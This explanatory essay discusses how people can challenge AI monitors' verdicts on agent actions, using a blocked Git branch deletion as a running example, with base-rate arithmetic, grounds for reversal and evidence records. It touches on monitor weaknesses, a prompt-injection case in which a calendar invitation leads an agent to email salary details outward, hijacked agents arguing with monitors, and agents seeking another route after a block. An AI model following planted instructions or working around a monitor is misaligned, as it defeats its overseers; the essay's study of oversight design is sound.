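# Making AI Oversight Verdicts Open to Challenge: Attached Evidence, Scores Split into Criteria, and Appeals

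## What a monitor's verdict is, and why it should be open to challenge

An AI monitor is a system, usually a language model, that reviews what an AI agent or its user does and allows, blocks, flags or scores it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. A verdict is the monitor's decision on a single action, transcript or user account. Monitors make mistakes. A verdict is contestable when someone can dispute it with evidence and get it changed if it is wrong.

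Monitors are now common. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made a monitor the default reviewer on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November, the monitor was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the monitor blocks at least one action in about one session in ten.

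### One blocked command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts a case from the company's incident log in which a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and it can be stored on the user's own machine or on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the shared ("remote") branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. The monitor blocks the command on the grounds that the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

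Whether the block is right depends on facts outside the command. The monitor has saved her colleagues' work if the user meant only her own branches, but it has stopped a legitimate job if the team had agreed that morning to clear the server and she was carrying that out. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. Each of its fifty scenarios places one operation in four contexts, two where the evidence authorises it and two where it does not, so a monitor that always blocks or always allows is wrong in half of the contexts.

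Their experiments also produced some blocks that involved no judgment. When they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured review with findings and evidence, it often produced output that the software could not read, and the software treated unreadable output as a refusal. In one run the system stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but it had judged and refused only 22 of them. It blocked the other 58 because of formatting errors, so anyone who wanted to dispute one of those blocks would have had no reasoning to examine.

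### How often a block is right

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17% for the Claude Code monitor, both measured on its own employees' sessions. The false negative rate is based on only 52 actions.

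Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most of the monitor's blocks can be wrong, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is about 400. Only about one in six of its roughly 483 blocks is therefore correct.

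The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, the share of blocks that are correct is 0.83*p* / (0.83*p* + 0.004(1 − *p*)).

| Dangerous actions | Right blocks per 100,000 actions | Wrong blocks per 100,000 actions | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
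| 1 in 200 | 415 | 398 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

Nobody has published the true rate of dangerous agent actions. The closest evidence is in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Anthropic used its model Claude to classify about a million agent actions and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Irreversible is a much wider category than dangerous (it includes emailing a customer), but if one in eight of the irreversible actions were dangerous, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 of all actions.

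Catching more of the dangerous actions would barely raise the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the monitor missed none, only one block in five would be correct. Halving the false positive rate would raise the share to 29%.

The monitor still gives the right verdict on more than 99.5% of the 100,000 actions, and human approval is worse. When Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding a second monitor is not an easy fix either. In one test by Jing and colleagues, adding a second reviewer behind a strong first one removed a single wrong approval and vetoed 171 legitimate requests. If this large a share of blocks will be wrong, it matters a good deal whether anyone can get them reversed.

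### What it means to contest a decision

The idea is much older than AI. Due process in American constitutional law requires a government to follow fair procedures before it deprives a person of liberty or property, and those procedures normally include understandable notice and a chance to object. In 2014 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in *The Scored Society* for extending such protections to automated scoring, using credit scores as their main example. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, proposed an individual right to contest AI decisions on the same model, when most American proposals favoured regulating whole systems in advance. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) recounts how researchers in human-computer interaction also took up contestability as a design problem, asking how to build systems that users and developers can dispute from within.

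In 2019, the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for AI, and its consultation drew dozens of different answers about what contesting a decision involves in practice. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned the principle. The respondents, mostly companies and academics, disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to accountability and fairness. But they agreed that somebody first has to settle what people can contest (the output alone, or also the design and the training data), who may contest it, who answers for the decision, and whether the review is internal or independent.

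To challenge a decision, a person must first learn that it exists and that there is a way to challenge it. She then needs enough of an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worth making, and a route to a reviewer. The reviewer re-examines the decision, and she receives the outcome, which she may be able to contest in turn. In the branch case, the first step can fail. The monitor sends its refusal to the agent, which usually looks for another way to proceed, and the user may not notice that anything happened.

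Transparency and explanation each cover part of openness to challenge and are easy to mistake for it. Transparency means that the user can find out that a monitor exists and read its rules. An explanation tells her why this command failed, in this case because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. She may have both and still have nobody to tell that the monitor is mistaken. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) adds that an account of how a system reached a decision does not show whether the decision complied with the rules that bind it. Checking that requires a record of the inputs, the circumstances and the version of the system at the time.

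Recourse is what someone can change to get a different verdict next time. The user could type "delete the remote branches merged before June" and let the agent try again. Doing so accepts the first block as correct. To contest the block, she would point to an earlier message in which she had named the remote branches, and ask for the block to be reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestability as backward-looking and adversarial. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also distinguish the two by whether the person presumes the decision is correct. The party running the system therefore has a reason to volunteer advice on recourse and a reason to withhold evidence of its own errors.

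An appeal is a formal request that starts a review. It is one way to contest a verdict, but it is of little use to a person who has no evidence to include. Huang and Grote separate two thresholds for that evidence: enough to show a serious possibility of error, which should trigger a review, and enough to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the first threshold, so a decision is contestable if the person receives enough information to meet it. For monitors, the wider sense of contestability, which also requires that wrong verdicts be changed, is more useful because information alone doesn't unblock a user's command.

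### Who might challenge a verdict

The agent is the first to learn of the block, and it has information about the deletion that the monitor lacks, because it has read the list of branches. The Claude Code monitor, as first described, read only the user's messages and the agent's commands, though Anthropic has since given it some facts about the state of the repository. The agent is trying to finish the task, so its account will lean towards allowing the deletion. If someone has planted instructions in a file that the agent read, its account may serve that person instead.

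The operator is the person or organisation that directs the agent and is responsible for what it does. Here that means the user and, above her, her employer. She knows what she meant by "old branches", which is information that neither machine has. She wants the job done, but she doesn't want to be responsible for deleting a colleague's month of work. Because she has reasons both to allow the deletion and to prevent it, her testimony has some value. It is worth less when the verdict concerns her own account, since a user banned for misuse will say that her intentions were innocent whether or not they were.

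There are at least two kinds of outsiders. One is the colleague whose branch is on the list, who knows whether it still matters. He would object to the deletion, and so would contest a verdict of "allow", but he is not in the session and will probably hear of it afterwards. The other kind is auditors and regulators, who may see thousands of verdicts without knowing much about any one of them. Users can do some of the auditing too. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar, Motahhare Eslami describes people who investigate algorithmic failures together and find harms that formal audits miss.

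According to the same report, an effective human overseer needs access to the relevant facts, power over the system, and fitting intentions. These conditions were meant for supervisors, but they also help explain why no single challenger is enough. The agent has facts but little power, and its intentions are uncertain. The user has authority over the task but often cannot see the information the monitor had. The colleague has the most to lose but has neither facts nor power when the decision is made.

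Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, build such inequalities into a score for a whole system *A*:

Contest(*A*) = α*E* + β*S* + γ min SR(*A*, *s*)

*E* records whether every party gets an explanation it can act on for every decision. *S* records whether every party has at least one decision it could challenge successfully. SR(*A*, *s*) is the success rate of party *s*, and the last term uses the minimum of these rates, so the worst-served party determines it. The Greek letters are weights. The last term rises when the monitor gets worse, because more of the challenges are then justified, but it also rises when a reviewer approves every challenge. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without checking which challenges deserved to succeed.

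### The case for, and the case against

The most obvious reason to let people challenge verdicts is the 400 wrong blocks. Most do little harm, since Anthropic says a wrong block usually leads to a single retry. But Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet repeated false refusals may switch the monitor off or grant the agent broader permissions, which would let dangerous actions through as well. A way to correct wrong blocks therefore helps keep the monitor useful.

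Challenges can also improve the monitor, since each successful one is a labelled example of an error, and a cluster of them may point to a bad rule. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on government AI by organisers of a 2024 workshop, makes the same point about public agencies. But challenges don't automatically lead to improvement. Lyons and colleagues recount Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which for four years matched welfare payments to tax returns and automatically demanded repayment, leaving people to prove that they owed nothing. Many of those affected never challenged their debts. A tribunal overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept running it until a class action forced it to concede that the scheme was unlawful.

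A third reason to allow challenges is that they can discipline the company that runs the monitor. Other people bear most of the harm from a wrong block, and the company may prefer not to hear about it. A duty to answer challenges shifts some of that burden back to the company. But it can also become an excuse. The AI Now Institute, a research group cited by Lyons and colleagues, found governments pointing to the existence of appeals as a reason to resist reform.

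Verdicts should also be open to challenge out of fairness to the people they affect. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. Fairness matters much more for someone who has lost an account that her work depends on than for one refused command, where a formal appeals process would be out of proportion.

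However, review costs money. At five minutes each, one person would need about 40 hours to review the 483 blocks in the example. Aler Tubella and colleagues partly address this by checking compliance only when someone contests a decision, which is cheaper than checking every decision in full. But most complaints then come from people with the time and knowledge to complain.

Contestability is a better remedy for wrong blocks than for wrong permissions, because challenging a verdict takes time. A blocked deletion can still go ahead later, since the branches will still be there in an hour, but the colleague's objection to a permitted deletion arrives too late to stop it. Moreira and colleagues give trading bots as an example of a system that acts too fast for humans to react at all.

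The security objections are harder to answer. A channel that lets an honest agent correct a monitor also lets a hijacked agent argue with it. Models trained against known criteria may learn to satisfy the wording without meeting the intent, and reasons specific enough to dispute can also show an attacker what to avoid. The Lawfare article argues that government contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct challenges. That position suits a formula for calculating benefits better than a detector of stolen credentials, because the person reading the detector's reasons may be the one who stole them.

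The balance between these considerations depends largely on how well a reviewer can tell wrong blocks from right ones. Suppose a reviewer reverses 90% of the 400 wrong blocks and mistakenly reverses 5% of the 83 right ones, which allows 360 harmless actions and about four dangerous ones. Leaving aside the work of reviewing, this does more good than harm only if a dangerous action does less than about 87 times as much damage as a needless block. If a needless block only forces a retry and a dangerous action could delete a team's branches, a 5% error rate is probably too high. For some actions, Anthropic accepts no mistaken approvals. It designed the monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

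## What counts as a ground for overturning a verdict

To tell wrong blocks from right ones, a reviewer needs some idea of what makes a block wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues compare a system's decision with the decision that fits the facts and with the one that the available evidence supports. Their examples are decisions about people, such as loan refusals and accusations of cheating in exams. They do not discuss agents or monitors, so applying their framework to the blocked branch deletion goes beyond what they proposed or tested.

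### Three versions of one decision

Let *y* be the fact that the decision-maker cares about but usually cannot observe, with a value of 1 or 0. For a bank, *y* = 1 means that the applicant will repay. For the branch command, let *y* = 1 mean that the user did not authorise deleting the shared branches, and let a decision of 1 mean "block". The normatively correct decision matches the fact:

*d*⋆ = *y*

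The monitor cannot see what the user meant. It has her messages, the command and some facts about the repository. Call these inputs *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that *y* = 1 given those inputs. The decision-maker also chooses a threshold, τ. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the inputs warrant at that threshold:

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ reflects how much risk of error the decision-maker accepts. With τ = 0.1, the monitor should block any deletion that has more than a one in ten chance of being unauthorised. This suits a decision-maker who thinks a wrongly permitted deletion is nine times as bad as a needless block.

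Nobody knows *p*. The monitor has only an estimate, *p̂*, and its copy of the inputs, *x̃*, may contain mistakes. The actual decision is therefore:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A verdict is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) differs from *d*⋆, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*). Suppose the inputs warrant a probability of 0.3 and the monitor blocks the deletion. The block is epistemically correct, but normatively wrong if the user had in fact authorised the deletion. A monitor can also misread the evidence and, by luck, block a deletion the user never wanted, in which case the verdict is normatively correct but epistemically wrong.

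Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern cases close to the one in dispute.

| Level | What has gone wrong | In the branch case | What can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact | The user had authorised the deletion | Evidence that the monitor never had |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what the inputs warrant | Her messages made authorisation clear enough, and the monitor blocked anyway | A wrong input, or disagreement between equally good models |
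| Somewhere contestability | Some similar case would get the wrong decision | The monitor would misjudge a slightly different deletion | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | Some similar case would get the wrong probability | The estimate is off for a slightly different deletion, perhaps without changing any verdict | LIME |

In their view, only the top two levels justify a reversal, because almost every model makes errors somewhere. A bank can rarely check the top level, since it learns only years later whether a loan was good. When a command is blocked, somebody can ask the user within a minute, although she has an interest in the answer.

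### Why standard explanations fall short

Researchers often present explanation methods as a way for people to contest a decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have flipped the decision. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on cases close to the one being decided, which gives each input a weight. Anchors finds a short list of conditions that almost always produce the same decision in those nearby cases, whatever the other inputs are.

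An explanation is evidence of error only if it conflicts with something people already believe. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant who was refused when requesting 1,344 but would have been accepted when requesting 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model is wrong about something. But the mistake could be the refusal at 1,344 or the acceptance at 1,382, and the explanation doesn't show which.

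They make the argument precise with an artificial model. Its only input, *x*, lies between 0 and 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The threshold is 0.5, so a lender should approve everyone from 0.5 upwards. The flawed model estimates the probability as 2*x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* above it, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her at 0.26. She can fairly say that two such similar people deserve the same answer, but the correct answer for both is refusal. LIME has the same problem with an applicant at 0.6. It correctly shows that a higher *x* lowers the model's score, when it should raise it, but the model is still right to approve everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

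The argument is weaker for Anchors. Its theorem assumes that a correct rule covers the person and calls for one decision, while the anchor shows that the model decided the opposite. But in that case the decision about her is itself wrong, not only a decision about some neighbour. The counterexample avoids this problem by using a person at 0.55 and a rule that covers only values below 0.5. Still, the rule is the ground for overturning the verdict, and she could have cited it without seeing an anchor.

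For commands, it is hard even to define a nearby case, because changing one letter can change what a command does. In Git, for example, changing `git branch -d` to `git branch -D` lets the command delete a local branch that holds unmerged work. It is sensible for a monitor to allow the first command and block the second.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, are more hopeful about explanations. They imagine a lender whose model counts employment as continuous only if the applicant has taken no career breaks. A refused applicant could learn from a list of weights that her breaks counted against her. If she could see the rule itself, she could object that it penalises people who take parental leave, and that objection would hold even if the model predicted repayment accurately. Explanations may therefore be poor evidence of a factual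 mistake but good evidence of an improper reason, as long as the reason shown is the one that produced the decision.

### Disagreement between equally good models

Anyone who trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and different choices would have produced another model that performs just as well. Statisticians call such a collection of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If its members split over a case, the verdict depended on an arbitrary choice. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the chance of an epistemic error:

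P(wrong) ≥ min(share of models that block, share of models that allow)

Suppose seven of ten equally good monitors block the branch deletion and three allow it. Whichever verdict is correct, at least three monitors are wrong, so a monitor picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

They count such a split as a possible ground for reversal, but it looks more like a ground for review. The smaller of two shares is never more than half, so the bound cannot show that a verdict is more likely wrong than right. If nine of the ten monitors would allow what the deployed one blocked, the bound is only 10%. A majority that large suggests the block was wrong, but all ten monitors learned from the same data and may make the same mistakes. In Huang and Grote's terms, a split can show a serious possibility of error without being enough to overturn the decision.

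AI judges do disagree. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compares three of them using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two large general-purpose models scored 0.80 with each other, but a smaller model tuned for safety scored only 0.24 and 0.28 with them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that individual judges are reasonably consistent with themselves but don't share a definition of safety. This makes their disagreement harder to use, because the bound applies to models that come from the same data and selection process. When judges from different makers apply different ideas of safety, their disagreement shows that the standard is unsettled, which is a complaint about the rule.

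A high rate of agreement between judges doesn't show that their verdicts are reliable either. The same study found categories where judges gave the same answer most of the time but kappa was near zero. If two monitors each flag 1% of actions at random, they agree on about 98% of actions even though neither has detected anything.

An institution could also reply that the problem is small or fixable. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that, in predicting reoffending, the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines an algorithm by Roth and Tolbert that updates two conflicting predictors until they agree on almost every case, without making either less accurate.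 But such repairs require cases whose true outcome is known, and the true outcome for a blocked deletion is unknown unless somebody asks the user what she meant.

Training ten monitors to settle whether one block was correct would be impractical. Running the same monitor ten times is easy, but it measures only the randomness in that monitor's output. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which takes its questions from administrative law, asks whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision again. A monitor that consistently misunderstands the request will repeat its decision when it is rerun.

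### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

A wrong input is the easiest ground to use. For example, a bank may have attached a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If the applicant proves the mistake and the model approves her on the corrected data, the bank can defend its refusal only by disputing its own model's new result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held about them and run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs, which they call what-if access. They also argue that EU data protection law already gives people a right to such evidence.

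In the branch case, the monitor's inputs might have listed the branches as holding unmerged work when the team had merged them all. If the monitor allows the command after the user corrects that entry, the block was wrong by the monitor's own standard. A single changed verdict is weak evidence with a language model, though, because style and phrasing can also change the verdict, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found for judges. A reviewer should run both the original and the corrected inputs several times.

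This ground is hard to combine with the previous one. A user who relies on the bound on disagreement assumes that the inputs are right and the model may be wrong, while a user who challenges an input assumes that the model is right about the corrected inputs. A user can therefore raise both only as alternatives, as lawyers often do.

A verdict can be overturned when every input was correct but a decisive fact was missing. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, meaning that adding features *E* to the original inputs *X* changes the warranted decision. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history that her professor had never seen. Similarly, a user whose command to clear a server was blocked could produce a chat from that morning in which the team agreed to clear it. The block should then be lifted, even if the monitor was right given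 the information it had. This is probably the most useful ground for challenging a monitor, because a monitor has access to so little of the work around a command. However, the user has to show why the chat matters.

The principle behind it, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947, is that people should judge on all the evidence available. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that an ideal decision-maker with more evidence makes no more wrong decisions on average. If every error counts equally, this is guaranteed only when the threshold is one half. Suppose τ = 0.1 and five of 100 indistinguishable commands are unauthorised. Each has a 5% probability of being unauthorised, so the monitor allows all 100 and makes five errors. New evidence then narrows the suspicion to 25 commands that include all five. Each of these now has a 20% probability, so the monitor blocks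 all 25 and makes 20 errors. By the standard that set the threshold, this is still an improvement, since five wrong permissions count as much as 45 needless blocks. Better evidence reduces the expected harm, but a company that tracks only the number of wrong verdicts could conclude that it had made the monitor worse.

The theorem also describes evidence that arrives in every case, whatever it shows, whereas someone appealing chooses what to submit. A user who wants her block lifted will send the message in which the team agreed to clear the server and may leave out the later one that postponed the job. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the challenger and the decision-maker both want the right answer. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides want different things. This happens when an agent is following planted instructions.

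### When the rule or the threshold is wrong

All of these grounds concern whether the decision-maker followed its own rule. A student might instead object to the rule itself, arguing that her school should not punish AI use at all or that its threshold leads to too many false accusations. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such objections are legitimate but set them aside, partly because research on fairness already covers them.

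A monitor's threshold for blocking an action depends on how much worse it is to permit an unauthorised action than to block an authorised one, and people can dispute that judgment. If the team keeps good backups, a wrongly permitted deletion may be only three times as bad as a needless block, which would put the right threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.1. A deletion with a 15% chance of being unauthorised should then go through, even though the monitor applied its existing rule correctly when it blocked it.

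The user can make this argument, but her one block is little evidence for it. Her employer can make a stronger case, because it can count the blocks across all its staff and estimate what they cost. The colleague whose branch is on the list might argue instead that even 0.1 is too lax. An auditor or regulator can compare error rates across many customers. Leofante and colleagues likewise name the bank manager or regulator as the person who would challenge a whole model, which requires an account of how the model behaves in general. The agent is the worst placed to make this argument, because a looser rule would always help it finish its task.

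*Designing for Contestation* asks whether to limit who may contest a decision. Some limits are sensible for individual verdicts, but limits on who may contest rules are dangerous if they leave people only individual appeals, which failed to stop Australia's robo-debt scheme. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) collects proposals for letting the people affected argue over a system's values while its developers are still building it. It warns that a single consultation can become "participation theater".

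### Checking a verdict against written norms

In a different tradition, people challenge a decision for breaking the norms that apply to it, regardless of whether it was accurate. *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer of the French computing institute Inria, describes a system that lets people contest a decision by citing norms and requires a justification in reply. The tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against the decision. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) draws the underlying distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. For example, "The applicant is too old" may fully explain a refused loan but be unlawful as a justification.

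Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice, because the framework needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. Aler Tubella and colleagues, who propose a similar check, give an example of such a norm. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt, the German competition authority examined Lufthansa's automated fares and asked, among other things, whether they were comparable to those of earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest checking this with a rule that a fare tier stay within 30% of its average price on the same route and day over the previous five years. They expect the method to work best where the regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world. A rule that no agent may delete a branch on a protected list meets that description, but a rule about "old" branches doesn't, because what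 counts as old depends on the team.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, ease the demand for completeness by treating the contest as a dialogue in which each side has to support only what the other disputes. The company that runs the monitor might begin by claiming that the deletion should stay blocked. The user denies it, so the company must give a reason, perhaps that she never said which branches she meant. She points to an earlier message that names the remote ones. Arguments that rest directly on the inputs are the strongest in this scheme, so the company loses unless it has an answer. The two sides still need an agreed language, a ranking of the remaining arguments, and a list of allowed kinds of argument, which Dignum and colleagues say should itself be open to contest.

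The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose the rule is to block deletions on a shared server unless the user has named the server, and a user typed only "clean up old branches", meaning the ones on the server. A check against the norm upholds the block because the monitor followed its rule. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, the block is wrong, and proof of the team's agreement should lift it. Their definitions are more useful for a single command, since the aim is to find out what the user authorised and she is there to ask. But nobody can verify what a user banned for misuse intended, so a reviewer may only be able to settle whether the company followed its published rules.

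## What evidence to attach to a verdict

A user can raise these grounds only if she can find out what the monitor read, which rule it applied and what it concluded. The company running the monitor has all this information at the time of the verdict but can lose it within days, as sessions expire and new versions of the monitor replace old ones. An evidence record is the material the company stores with a verdict so that someone else can examine it later.

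### A record of the blocked deletion

Here is a complete record for the branch case, with invented details where Anthropic's account gives none.

| Field | Entry | Challenge that is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `git push origin --delete login-fix search-test old-api`, 3 November, 10:42, blocked before it ran | The monitor misread the command |
| Origin | Message 1, typed by the user: "clean up old branches". Message 4, Git's list of shared branches. The agent picked the three names. | The user did ask for this, or a planted instruction caused it |
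| Rule | Rule 7: block irreversible deletion of shared data unless the user has authorised it | The rule does not cover this action, or is a bad rule |
| Finding | Message 1 does not say whether the user meant her own branches or the shared ones. Estimated probability that she did not authorise the deletion: 0.3 | The evidence does not support the conclusion |
| Threshold | Block above 0.1 | The monitor is too strict |
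| Versions | Monitor 4.1, prompt 23, rule list 9, sampling settings | The same monitor would decide differently on corrected inputs |
| Not seen | The team's chat, whether anyone had merged the branches, whether backups exist | A decisive fact was missing |
| Reversal | The user may allow this command once. Only the repository's administrator may change rule 7. | Any challenge, since nobody has the authority to act on it |
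| Writer | The monitor's own service, which the agent cannot edit. The Git server separately logs deletions that go ahead. | Somebody altered the record or left something out |

The action field needs the exact command, because a summary such as "tried to delete old branches" would not show whether the command targeted the shared server. It also needs the branch names, because the agent found them with a pattern that could match different branches a day later.

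The origin field separates what the user typed from what the agent read or chose for itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a made-up calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise her week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send her salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then email it. A monitor that can trace both steps back to the invitation blocks them and records the source. A check at the email tool would detect only an outside recipient, so it could not tell this email from one the user had requested.

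The finding and the threshold need separate fields because the user is best placed to dispute the finding, while her employer is best placed to dispute the threshold. Many monitors return only "allow" or "block", in which case the record should state that no score exists. A score of 0.3 can be read as meaning that three in ten such deletions are unauthorised only if someone has compared the model's scores with known cases.

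Version numbers let a reviewer rerun the version of the monitor that made the decision, rather than a later one. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a marking scheme into a fixed checklist before any marking begins and stores a hash of the checklist, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. A company that published the hash of its rule list in advance could prove to a blocked user that it had not rewritten rule 7 afterwards.

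Surapani and colleagues list seven kinds of information that an agent's log should hold, but none of them covers what the monitor could not see. Without that field, readers can mistake a gap in the evidence for a finding. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell if documents were still in force, given the texts and a publisher's list of replacements. After the researchers deleted some entries from the list, the judges caught markedly fewer of the replaced documents than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. This happened even when the list stated, truthfully, only that it recorded no replacement. When the researchers labelled the list as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of their earlier performance, but their earlier false alarms also returned. The record in the branch case should therefore read "did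 not check whether the branches were merged" rather than "no merge found".

To make denials reversible, Surapani and colleagues would let the user approve a denied action once, narrow its scope, or confirm the denial. In the branch case, she could allow the deletion, limit it to branches the team has merged, or leave the block in place.

### Judges that read and judges that check

A monitor can fill in these fields only with what it has. The simplest kind reads a fixed bundle of text. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write such a judge as

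*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

where *x* is the thing under review, *C* is the context supplied with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. They contrast it with a judge that is itself an agent and runs checks before it decides. At step *t* this judge chooses a check, *a*ₜ, based on what it has found so far, *s*ₜ. It receives a result, *o*ₜ, and updates its findings. After the last step, *T*, it turns them into a verdict:

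*s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and *ŷ* = *g*(*s*_T)

In the branch case, a judge that only reads sees only the request and the command. A judge that runs checks could use Git to find out which of the three branches the team has merged, look up who last worked on each and when, and open the list of protected branches. Each result can go into the record with the command that produced it, so the user can rerun that command and dispute the result. But no check on the repository can show which branches she meant, so somebody still has to ask her.

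The evidence a judge sees may affect its verdicts more than its ability does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied only the material shown to judges on seven public benchmarks. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it retrieved did not say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price per square foot. On a benchmark of factual claims, where 0.5 is chance, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their scores were this close even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

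More material can also make judges less accurate. A plausible but wrong document raised false positives from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judges' recall, the share of real errors they found, by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The evidence that judges do better when they run their own checks is mixed. You et al. compare five such judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on three benchmarks. On RM-Bench, the best judge that runs checks scored 83.7, against 73.9 for the best ordinary one, but the other four scored below all three ordinary judges. On JudgeBench, an ordinary judge came out ahead, 67.7 to 66.7. In these benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two finished answers and has little to look up, so they are a poor guide to cases like the branch deletion, where the deciding facts lie outside the transcript.

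Running checks can also introduce errors. A judge that opens files can read instructions that an attacker planted there, and one that misreads a tool's output can produce a wrong verdict that looks well supported. Checks also delay the agent. A company could run them only on contested verdicts, but the repository may have changed by then. As a compromise that adds little delay, the company could save the state of the three branches when the monitor blocks the command and analyse that state only if the user objects.

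### Checking quotations against the log

A monitor that cites evidence can misquote it or make it up, but a simple program can catch this. The program numbers every message in the log, and the monitor must give a message number and copy the words it relies on. The program then searches that message for those exact words and rejects the finding if they are missing. It should also check who wrote the message, since a sentence in a file the agent opened is not an instruction from the user.

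Hong and colleagues' system for marking essays and other texts splits each text into numbered units, requires the judge to cite evidence for the items on its checklist, and tests each citation against a fixed rule. When they removed the evidence step, agreement with human markers fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.71 to 0.68 on student essays, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each drop is within the margin of error, so the better argument for citations is that they let other people check the score. Kumar and colleagues did find a gain in accuracy. Numbering the sentences of the source and requiring a citation for every complaint cut a judge's false positives by about a seventh, from 3.36 to 2.88.

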